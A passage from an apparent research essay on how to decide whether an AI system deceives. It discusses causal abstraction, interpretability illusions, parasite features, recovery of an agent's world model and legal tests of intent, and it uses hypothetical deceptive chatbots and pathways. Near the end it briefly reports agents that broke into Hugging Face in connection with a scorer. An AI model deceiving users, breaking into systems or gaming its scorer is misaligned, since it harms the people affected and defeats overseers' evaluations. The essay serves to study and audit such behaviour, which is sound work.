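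David Chalmers objected to step 1 instead. He argued that a mapping must also hold for what would have happened if the object had been in another state or received another input, whereas Putnam's mapping covers only the states that the rock actually went through. But Chalmers found this requirement too weak, because an object still implements every automaton without inputs if it has one part that steps reliably through a series of states, like a clock, and another that stays wherever someone sets it, like a dial. He therefore also required the automaton's state to have several components, each matched to its own part of the object, and the parts to affect one another as the components do.

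*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses causal abstraction to make this requirement exact. Each variable of the algorithm needs its own group of variables in the network, and intervening on the variable must have the same effect as the matching intervention on its group.

### Any network, any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under five assumptions, every network matches every algorithm on every swap of activity between inputs if the alignment map can be any reversible function of a layer's activity. A match found with such a map therefore does not rule out contrived variables.

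1. One could list the possible inputs one by one, as with strings of text.
2. No two inputs produce the same activity in any layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some pattern of activity that leads to it.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. Without any intervention, the network gives the right answers for the task.

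The proof constructs the map layer by layer. By assumption 2, a layer's activity identifies the input, so the map can translate the activity into new coordinates, one of which holds the value that the algorithm's variable has on that input. The other coordinates hold everything else about the input. Swapping in a different value of the variable gives a combination of coordinates that no input produces. The map can translate such combinations back into any activity we like, so we choose activity that makes the network output what the algorithm requires. Assumption 3 guarantees that such activity exists.

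The map is in effect a lookup table, like Putnam's "s₁ or s₃". Assumption 5 also has a counterpart in Putnam's argument, which required only the right outputs. The other assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that, if we ignore rounding, transformers, the type of network behind most language models, almost certainly satisfy assumption 2 before training. They concede that assumption 3 can fail in theory.

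The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, so they also tried to learn one, using small reversible neural networks as alignment maps. The first task was a version of the earlier one about two pairs of shapes. With linear maps, the algorithm that checks each pair separately fitted much worse in a network's third layer than in earlier ones, which suggested that the network had combined the two checks by then. With the more flexible maps, the algorithm fitted almost perfectly in every layer. Even in untrained networks, over 80% of swaps matched the algorithm's predictions.

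The second task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm has one variable, for the order in which the names appear. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. In untrained models of every size, they found maps under which every swap matched. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but their most flexible map fitted the model almost perfectly at every stage of training.

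These results go beyond the theorem, because untrained models do not satisfy assumption 5. Accuracy under swaps counts only runs with a swap, so a flexible map can do the task itself by reading the names from the activity and then writing in whatever makes the model output the correct name.

Chalmers's reply does not help here, because the match holds for every input and every swap, including those that never occurred, and each of the algorithm's variables has its own coordinate. But these coordinates need no longer be separate physical parts. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that receives two pairs of shapes and has two intermediate variables. D₁ records whether the first pair matches, and D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four shapes. Nothing in the circuit records whether the second pair matches, but a map can define a variable for it, because the second pair matches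 exactly when D₁ and D₂ agree. To set "the first pair matches" to false in the new description, we have to fix D₁ at false and also replace D₂'s rule with "the second pair differs", which is closer to rewiring the circuit than to setting one of its variables.

Trained networks usually spread a variable over many neurons that also carry other things, so a defender of Chalmers who required each variable to have its own group of neurons would often miss variables that are there. In the network that compared pairs of shapes, researchers found no match for the algorithm among groups of neurons, but found one after rotating the coordinates. We therefore need to allow some maps that mix neurons and exclude others, but there is no principled place to draw the line. If we allow only linear maps, we may miss variables that a network stores in some other way, and if we allow every map, we can find anything.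 Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

### Interpretability illusions

Many researchers use only linear maps, and often only rotations. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that even a single direction in a network's activity can be misleading. Its simplest example is a network that outputs its input. For an input x, the three hidden neurons have the values h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and the output is 2h₂ + h₃. The input therefore affects the output through h₃. The output doesn't depend on h₁, and h₂ could affect it but is always 0.

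Suppose the network runs on 1, and we swap in activity from a run on 5.

| What we swap | h₁, h₂, h₃ afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h₁ | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h₂ | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h₃ | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

In the last row, the difference between the two runs comes from h₁, and the swap moves half of it into h₂, which changes the output. Judged by the output, this direction carries the number as well as h₃ does, although the network uses neither h₁ nor h₂ to pass the number on.

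Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, on sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. They searched a block of neurons that earlier work had found to contribute little to the task, looking for a direction that records which name comes first. About three-quarters of the dimensions of this block's activity have no effect on anything later in the network. The table shows how much each swap reduced GPT-2's preference for the right name. A reduction of more than 100% means that the preference reversed on average.

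| What they swapped | Reduction in preference | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| all activity in the block | −8% | 0.0% |
| a learned direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| the same direction without the part that nothing reads | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| a learned direction in the network's main running state | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Swapping everything in the block slightly strengthened the preference for the right answer, but swapping only one direction in it removed almost half of that preference. Most of this effect depended on the part of the direction that the rest of the network does not use, as in the toy network. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. They do not reject the method altogether, because the direction in the main running state held up in further tests.

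Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the test for illusions also rejects genuine variables. They calculate that removing the part of h₃ that cannot affect the output lowers the output after the swap from 5 to 1.8, which would make h₃ an illusion too. But the output falls because removing part of the direction also shortens it. If we restore its length to 1, as an ordinary swap along a direction requires, the output is 5 again. The halfway direction also gives 5 when we treat it the same way, so the test cannot distinguish it from h₃ in this toy network.

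Their more general point does not depend on that calculation. A real variable will usually vary partly in directions that later parts of the network ignore, so overlap with those directions is not evidence that a variable is fake. They also consider 4.2% of answers too few to show that the method had found anything, since they often see accuracies around 85%. Makelov and colleagues anticipate this objection by noting that several parts of GPT-2 contribute to this answer, and that three contributions of this size would change it.

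### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader problem, in which a direction can mislead even when the network ignores no part of it. The paper starts with a thought experiment about a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. One neuron is added to the model to record whether the subject is masculine (−1) or feminine (+1). The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves as before. But there is a direction at 45° to both this neuron and the direction that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. Swapping activity along it between "the man" and "the woman" changes the verb from "is" to "are". Anyone who judged only by the swap would conclude that the model uses gender to choose the number of the verb.

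A parasite feature combines two directions that the network does not connect. One separates the inputs into two groups, and the other steers the output. The paper proves that an invertible linear map can join them if a swap between groups pushes activity past the point where the output changes and a swap within a group does not. Under stricter conditions, a rotation is enough.

The proof assumes that the network and the algorithm already agree without a swap, though this is not among its listed conditions. In the gender example they disagree, because the model writes "The woman next to the counter is" where the false rule requires "are". A swap between two sentences about women leaves "is" in place. The experiment on this rule measured only how far swaps shifted the probabilities of singular and plural verbs.

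In that experiment, a rotation followed by a linear map on two of the new coordinates found the parasite in Pythia-1B. It also worked in Qwen2-1.5B, where at the best layer it multiplied the odds of the verb form that the false rule requires by about 17, compared with about 8 for a rotation alone. In GPT-2 medium, both methods multiplied those odds by about 12.

Everyone knows that English verbs don't agree with gender, so this parasite is harmless. The second experiment is more worrying because the variable is plausible. Llama-3.1-8B gets over 99% of two-digit additions right, and one might expect it to have a variable for carrying the one. In 27 + 64 = 91, the last digits add up to 11, so we carry a one. If we swap in the carry value from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, the answer should become 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable. The slightly more flexible map found one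 that passed this test on new sums, but three further results suggest that this variable was a parasite.

- The same kind of map could also make the presence of a carry change the answer by 1, 2, 3 or any other number up to 9. It succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for every number, although only a change of 10 makes arithmetical sense.
- When the researchers deleted the two coordinates that the map had found, Llama's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting two random directions left it at about 99.1%.
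- Moving the activity along one diagonal of the plane formed by the two coordinates changed the answer, but sums with and without a carry differed along the other diagonal. For a genuine variable, the agreement of verbs with singular and plural subjects, the two directions lined up.

Networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so the small drop in accuracy does not by itself prove that the network wasn't using the tested variable. Llama may also have a real carry variable that it stores in a way linear maps cannot find. But high accuracy under swaps was not good evidence that the network used the tested variable.

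Parasite features are a different problem from non-identifiability, in which several explanations fit a network equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to check every candidate explanation. They found that several algorithms could fit one network, several circuits could reproduce its behaviour, and several interpretations could fit one circuit. A parasite, by contrast, could be spurious even if it were the only match a search found.

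### Manufacturing an intention to deceive

An auditor could use the same trick to produce evidence of deception. Suppose a shop's chatbot gives false answers to vaguely worded questions because it misunderstands them. Three neurons matter here:

- V is 1 if the question is vague and −1 if it is clear;
- U is 1 if the customer seems inexperienced and −1 otherwise, and nothing reads it;
- S is 0 on all the questions in the test.

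The chatbot answers falsely if V + 2S is greater than 0. In the test conversations, inexperienced customers always ask vague questions and experienced ones always ask clear questions.

The auditor proposes a coarse model with one intermediate variable, "intends to deceive". This variable is 1 when the customer is inexperienced, and the chatbot answers falsely exactly when the variable is 1. To find it in the network, the auditor rotates the coordinates so that one of them points halfway between U and S, and swaps that coordinate's value between conversations.

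| Customer | Swap from | V, U, S | V + 2S | Answer | Coarse model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| experienced | none | −1, −1, 0 | −1 | true | true |
| experienced | inexperienced | −1, 0, 1 | 1 | false | false |
| inexperienced | none | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | false | false |
| inexperienced | experienced | 1, 0, −1 | −1 | true | true |

A swap between two customers of the same kind changes nothing, as the coarse model predicts. The coarse model therefore matches the chatbot perfectly, with and without swaps, even though the chatbot's answers never depend on who the customer is. With more flexible maps, the auditor could add variables such as "knows the truth" and "thinks the customer is gullible", because the theorem covers every algorithm that gives the right outputs.

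The verdict also depends partly on the variable's label. If the variable stood for "gets confused by inexperienced customers", the coarse model's equations would be the same, but the false answers would be mistakes. Geiger and colleagues adopt three conditions for something in a network to represent a property. It must carry information about the property, the network must use that information for the task, and it must be able to misrepresent the property. U carries information about the customer, but the chatbot does not use it. The swap connects U to S, which makes it look as if the chatbot does.

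Ward and colleagues' definition of intention gives some protection against contrived variables, because it depends on whether the system would act differently if the outcome were guaranteed, not on whether someone has labelled a variable "intends". This chatbot would misread vague questions even if its customers were certain to end up misinformed, so by this definition it does not intend to misinform them. The protection is lost if the auditor uses the contrived variable instead of that test.

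### Restrictions on the map

Requiring linear maps would exclude the lookup tables in the 2025 proof, but not the chatbot's false intention, which needed only a rotation, and rotations are linear. It would also exclude some genuine variables. Researchers have found that small recurrent networks (networks that process a sequence one item at a time) can store repeated symbols in a way that no linear map separates. The direction of the activity encodes the symbol's identity, and its size encodes the symbol's position. Geiger and colleagues knew of no such case in a large pretrained language model, so linear maps may still be a reasonable first choice there.

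Preferring the simplest map that matches well seems a more flexible rule, and there is some support for it. As the 410-million-parameter Pythia model trained, Sutter and colleagues needed simpler and simpler maps to match it to the algorithm. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only at the end, when the model had learned the task. They were inclined to take this as a sign that the linear maps had found something real, but they could not formally justify the inference.

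Goodman's example shows why it is hard to rule out contrived variables for being complicated. Someone whose language has "grue" but not "green" needs a date to define green, so which property is simpler depends on the starting vocabulary. In a network, simplicity likewise depends on the choice of coordinates. The auditor's variable in the chatbot is complicated if we start with neurons, since it mixes two of them, but it is a single number in the rotated coordinates. Makelov and colleagues concede a similar point about their toy network, where a rotation would give the halfway direction the role of h₃. They argue that such a rotation in GPT-2 would have to combine different components of the network, so the architecture gives some reason to prefer one set of coordinates.

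**Generalisation to new inputs** is a better test for catching lookup tables. When Sutter and colleagues trained an alignment map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, accuracy was low. But parasites can pass such a test. In one experiment in *Parasite Features*, a map made Llama's judgment of a review's sentiment depend on whether the review was about food or entertainment. On nouns and adjectives absent from the training data, swaps still made the intended judgment about 37 times more likely relative to the alternative.

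The chatbot's contrived variable would pass a test on any number of new conversations in which inexperienced customers ask vague questions. It would fail as soon as an inexperienced customer asked a clear question, because the coarse model predicts a false answer and the chatbot gives a true one. An auditor should therefore look for inputs on which the proposed variable and its rivals predict different behaviour, without using swaps, since a swap can create the effect it is supposed to detect.

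Restricting interventions to the network's normal activity would exclude the chatbot's variable in this test, because S is always 0 in ordinary conversations and the swap sets it to 1 or −1. But if other questions sometimes set S to 1, the swap could produce activity that the chatbot does reach in normal use, though not from these questions. Many parasites are like this, since the network can use their steering direction for something else.

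Applied strictly, the rule also excludes good interventions. In the toy network, h₁ and h₃ are always equal, so swapping h₃ alone gives a state, (1, 0, 5), that no input produces. A swap that changes the output and stays within normal activity has to replace h₁ and h₃ together, so it can't show which of them carries the number. A workable version would have to specify which departures from normal activity are harmless, and that requires knowing something about how the network works.

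Deleting the proposed variable is another useful check. If we fix U at 0, the chatbot's answers stay the same, which counts against the auditor's model. But the check can wrongly count against a genuine variable if the network has a backup for it, since the backup can keep the answers the same.

Geiger and colleagues hold that a network implements an algorithm relative to a class of allowed maps, and they are inclined to accept the result even when every map is allowed. We can still use an unrestricted map to control the network so that it behaves as the algorithm would. They would restrict maps in explanations rather than in the definition of implementation. We usually want to understand a network beyond the inputs we have already tested, so a good explanation should also let us predict what it will do on new inputs and after further training.

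There is some evidence that well-chosen maps achieve this. Geiger and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who used only linear maps and found that locating an algorithm's variables helped to predict a language model's behaviour on changed versions of a task. For example, a model that checks whether a price lies between two numbers might be given prices in Turkish lira instead of dollars. Roughly, the model answered correctly when it matched the new input to an algorithm it already had.

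Choosing the coarse model with the closest fit also affects what counts as a mistake. Suppose a network that compares pairs of shapes gets one pair wrong. A coarse model that includes this exception fits perfectly, and under that model the network follows an odd rule without error. To say that the network misrepresented the pair, we have to prefer the simpler rule, which fits slightly worse. An auditor faces the same choice with a chatbot that gives a few false answers. If the auditor always chooses the closest fit, those answers may count as neither lies nor mistakes, because a model that reproduces every answer includes the false ones in the chatbot's rule.

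## Which model should settle the verdict

Ruling out contrived variables usually leaves several reasonable causal models, which can still give different verdicts. In three earlier cases, a sensible change to the model reversed the verdict, so those cases are useful for comparing the proposed rules for choosing a model.

- **The exaggerated message.** A shop's messaging system makes a user feel urgency and believe something false. It intends the false belief if one variable covers both effects, but not if each has its own.
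- **The relay and the reporter.** A network announces that a weak army is strong. The whole network deceives T, but the part that only repeats the word it receives makes an honest mistake.
- **The two pathways.** A rote pathway R and a deceptive pathway D both fire, and R blocks D's output. D is a cause of the falsehood in the coarse model but not in the detailed one.

### The agent's own model

Ward and colleagues judge intention using the agent's own causal model, so they say that Louis did not intend to run over his uncle. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, describes an English ruling, reported in 1961, that instead held that people intend the natural consequences of their acts as a reasonable person would foresee them. English law soon dropped this test because it blurred the line between murder and manslaughter.

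The drawback of using the agent's own causal model is that an investigator has to find out what it is. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that a sufficiently adaptable agent must at least have learned one. Suppose the agent is told how an intervention has changed its environment and still does almost as well as possible. If this holds for interventions on every variable and for random mixtures of them, an investigator can recover an approximate causal model of everything that affects the agent's utility from its policies alone. Except in a few finely tuned environments, the model is exact if the agent always chooses the best policy.

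The proof works by finding the points at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose a doctor scores 1 for each correct diagnosis and has to diagnose patients without examining them. Everyone on the ward has taken a drug, and we want to know the probability p that a patient is still infected. We tell the doctor that a share q of the patients, chosen at random, are certainly cured. The chance of infection is now (1 − q)p, so a good doctor stops diagnosing infection when this falls below one half. If the doctor switches at q = 0.375, then p = 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8. Repeating this on a ward without the drug shows what effect the doctor thinks the drug has.

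The theorem is of limited help in judging deception because it covers only tasks in which the agent's decision does not affect its utility by changing the environment, such as a diagnosis that someone marks right or wrong. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the outcome lies on a path from its decision to its utility, so in these tasks the agent can intend nothing except the utility itself. Richens and Everitt expect the theorem to extend to other tasks, however, because the restriction mainly simplifies their proofs.

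Even then, the theorem recovers only variables that affect the agent's utility. The false belief in the exaggerated message doesn't affect it, so we would still not know whether the system represents that belief separately from urgency. The theorem also recovers a model close to the truth, because only an agent with an accurate model can adapt so well, and Louis would fail its conditions. The theorem therefore helps least when an agent's model differs most from an outsider's, which is when this rule matters most.

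A later result covers agents whose actions change the world. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) give an agent a choice between two incompatible goals and infer from its choice which one is more likely to succeed. From enough of these choices, they can estimate the probability that an action leads from one state to another. If the true probability is 0.5, and the agent achieves goals of up to 51 steps at least 90% as often as the best possible agent would, the estimate is off by at most about 0.11. In a simulated environment with 20 states, the method worked even though the agent failed completely at some goals.

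The method recovers nothing from an agent that pursues only immediate results, and it can't show which of two simultaneous events causes the other. Richens and colleagues say that they recover how the environment actually works, and that an agent need not use this knowledge when it plans. The method would recover the agent's own model if we assumed that the agent does almost as well as possible by its own estimate, but that assumes it has a model. Language models also complicate the method because they choose words partly by chance. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that act randomly, but the recovered model is less accurate.

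An investigator who sees only ordinary behaviour learns much less. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how well each works. The paper constructs two causal models that agree on every result of either treatment but disagree about patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a good level.

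| Model the AI might have | Chance of a good outcome, treatment 0 | Chance of a good outcome, treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| first | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| second | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The AI would choose treatment 1 for these patients if it had the first model and treatment 0 if it had the second, and its past behaviour doesn't show which it has. Watching it in more environments narrows the possibilities but can't settle every question. Bellot and colleagues prove that behaviour alone can never show that an AI intends to be unfair, if that intent depends on what the AI thinks would have happened to the same person in another group.

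For the exaggerated message, an investigator could let the system use a truthful countdown instead, without any penalty. If the system switches, its own model doesn't treat a false belief as necessary for urgency, so the false belief was a side effect. Using the agent's own model does not help us choose between the relay, the reporter and the whole network, because each would have its own model if we treated it as the agent. In the example with two pathways, D's own model can show what D was aiming at, but whether D succeeded also depends on R, which D can't see.

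### One apt model or all of them

Philosophers disagree about whether one apt model is enough to establish a cause or whether, as Hall believes, the causal claim must hold in every apt model. McDonald regards the choice as a convention, since either rule works if the account of aptness excludes the models it should.

Halpern's construction with the antidote shows how much depends on that account. Suppose every conservative extension of an apt model were also apt. If being a cause in one apt model were enough, any fact would be a cause of any unrelated fact, because some extension always makes it one. If a fact had to be a cause in every apt model to count as one, the lightning would no longer be a cause of the forest fire. The fire has the same equation as the model in which the antidote is a cause, so adding a variable that copies the dropped match reverses the verdict on the lightning.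 The match loses its status in the same way, and only causes that pass the but-for test would be sure to keep theirs.

Philosophers devised these readings for causes, but we can also apply them to intention. Both models of the exaggerated message have exclusive, exhaustive and distinct variables. The system intends the false belief if one model is enough, but not if all must agree. We can't use either reading to decide which model is better, but they suit different jobs. An auditor could investigate when one reasonable model gives a verdict of deception, and accuse someone only when all of them do.

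On both readings, the whole network deceives T, whether or not the model includes the relay's word. The readings give different verdicts on the two pathways unless we also adopt McDonald's criterion of Evident Mediation. That criterion excludes the coarse model because D's output partially mediates between R and the falsehood. With the coarse model excluded, D is not a cause on either reading.

### The level that fits the effect

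The philosopher Stephen Yablo argued that a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning that we should describe it neither more specifically nor more generally than the effect requires. In McDonald's adaptation of a standard example, Sophie the pigeon pecks at anything red, and she pecks at a scarlet chip. "Scarlet" is too specific, because she would also have pecked at a crimson chip. For Alice, who pecks only at scarlet things, "red" is too general. James Woodward puts the idea in terms of interventions. A good description of a cause shows when the effect would have been different and leaves out distinctions that make no difference to it.

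The right level therefore depends on which effect we ask about, since total cholesterol can be proportional to one disease and not to another. It also depends on what could have happened. In Alice's factory every red chip is scarlet, so "red" fits her pecking as well as "scarlet" does.

Urgency is the proportional cause of the user's click on the exaggerated message, so the false belief is left out. If we ask instead why the user later complained, the false belief may be the proportional cause. In the case of the relay and the reporter, the relay's word and the reporter's announcement always match, so we cannot use proportionality to determine which part made the decision. In the case with two pathways, the proportional cause is "R or D fired", which does not single out D.

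A related rule, choosing the model that predicts best, gives clearer answers here. If someone changes how T responds and only the relay adapts, a model that treats the reporter as the decision-maker will make the wrong prediction. The detailed model of the pathways predicts what happens when an engineer cuts off one pathway's output, and in that model D is not a cause. The main objection is that contrived variables can also predict the tested cases perfectly.

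### What the verdict is for

A court, an engineer and a customer may need different things from a verdict. Ashton starts from what courts need and lists twelve requirements for a definition of algorithmic intent. Several of them settle choices that a modeller would otherwise have to make:

- The agent must have had another action available.
- Investigators judge what was foreseeable by the agent's own estimates when it acted.
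- If the agent had to bring something about to reach its goal, it intended that too.
- Side effects that the agent thought almost certain count as obliquely (indirectly) intended.
- Failing to achieve a result does not cancel the intention.

Ashton applies the requirement about side effects to a bomb planted on a plane for the insurance money. The bomb is unreliable, so the passengers will probably live. But they will almost certainly die if it goes off as planned, so the bomber obliquely intends their deaths. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) gives a formal definition that does not require knowing the agent's utility function. An investigator could then examine which outcomes a system predicted without first working out its goals.

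Courts also need a model of the world as it is, because recklessness and negligence partly concern what someone ought to have known. Jurors can judge that for people by drawing on shared human experience. Ashton points out that algorithms have no such common knowledge, so a court would have to ask experts what a reasonable algorithm would know.

In English law, the civil wrong of deceit requires a false statement of fact, knowledge that it is false, an intention that the other person act on it, and harm to that person from doing so. Ashton cites the view that oblique intention is enough. Suppose the exaggerated message also makes the user stop comparing prices, and the system knows this is almost certain to happen. The system then obliquely intends this result, whether the causal model represents the user's state of mind with one variable or two. If the system also knows that the claim is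 false and the user overpays, its behaviour meets all four requirements.

The other two cases show how purposes can conflict. A customer deals with the whole network, so a complaint can reasonably treat the network as the deceiver, but an engineer needs to know that the relay is at fault. In the case with two pathways, someone seeking compensation needs to know that R produced the falsehood, while a company deciding whether to release the system should worry about D, whose attempt happened to fail.

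One of Ashton's clauses shows how a legal purpose can stretch a concept. Under it, an investigator may infer direct intent if the agent could have done something else that it thought less likely to cause the result. Read literally, this means that Bob, who burned down his garage for the insurance, directly intended to destroy Alice's car, because leaving the garage alone would have spared it. Ashton replies that courts already infer intent from actions because they cannot observe people's thoughts. But the clause removes the distinction between an aim and a foreseen side effect, which many people think matters morally.

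### Accepting relative verdicts

Under McDonald's causal relativism, there is no need to find a single correct model. We could likewise state the model whenever we give a verdict of deception. The obvious objection is that a court has to convict or acquit, so it cannot use a verdict of "guilty in one model".

McDonald's partial answer is that some choices of causal model are more useful than others. People prefer causal claims that hold across many everyday situations without requiring them to track unusual facts. Blaming the prince's biscuits for the wilted plant would be odd, because that claim depends on a peculiar lock and the layout of the palace. Similarly, a verdict about a chatbot is more useful if it holds for ordinary customers and prompts than if it depends on the wording of one test.

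### Where the rules conflict

The table gives each rule's answer to one question about each case.

| Rule | Did the messaging system intend the false belief? | Does the whole network deceive T? | Did D cause the falsehood? |
|---|---|---|---|
| agent's own model | no, if it separates belief from urgency | yes, once we take the network as the agent | unsettled |
| one apt model is enough | yes | yes | yes, without Evident Mediation |
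| all apt models must agree | no | yes | no |
| proportionality | no, if the effect is the click | unsettled | unsettled |
| best prediction | no | yes | no |
| legal purpose | yes, obliquely | yes | no, but it made an attempt |
| relative verdicts | depends on the variables | depends on the boundary | depends on the variables |

The rules conflict most over the exaggerated message, for two reasons. One is that the legal rule counts near-certain side effects as intended, and no evidence about the causal model could settle whether we should. The other reason is the question of whether belief and urgency need separate variables. That question is partly empirical, and the countdown test could help settle it.

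In the network case, there is little real conflict once the investigator says which system is under investigation. In the two-pathway case, the only rule that counts D as a cause relies on a model that can't represent cutting off one pathway's output. An engineer can run that experiment, which is a good reason to prefer the detailed model.

We can combine the rules, because they partly answer different questions. We should use the agent's own model to judge its intentions. What the agent caused depends on the world, so to judge that we should use a model whose variables investigators can set separately. The purpose of the verdict determines whether side effects count. If reasonable models still lead to different verdicts, we should report the disagreement.

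### What to report with a verdict

An investigator who says that a system deceived someone should state

- the variables in the causal model and the values each can take;
- the decision, and the system that made it;
- what that system observed at the time, with the evidence that it used the information;
- the alternatives used for comparison, including at least one that would not have achieved the outcome;
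- whether the verdict changes in nearby models, for example if we split or merge an outcome, add another possible motive, or judge a whole episode instead of one message.

A report on the exaggerated message might read: "When the alternative is the plain message, the system intended the click. It also intended the false belief if the model merges belief with urgency, but not if the model separates them. When the alternative is a slightly more costly truthful countdown, the system intended neither the click nor the false belief." This is longer than "the system deceived the user", but a reader who disagrees can see which choice to dispute.

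Recent evaluations report some of this. MASK, a 2025 benchmark of honesty under pressure, specifies the proposition and checks that the model's answers about it are stable, but it doesn't compare the model's reply with alternatives. Cooney and colleagues' 2026 tests of lie detectors compare several kinds of evidence about what a model believes, but a verdict of deception depends on more than belief.

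The 2026 investigation of the agents that broke into Hugging Face comes closest, because it sets out the competing motives and reports how hard they were to tell apart. But it does not test whether the agents would have broken in if they had already known how the scorer worked.
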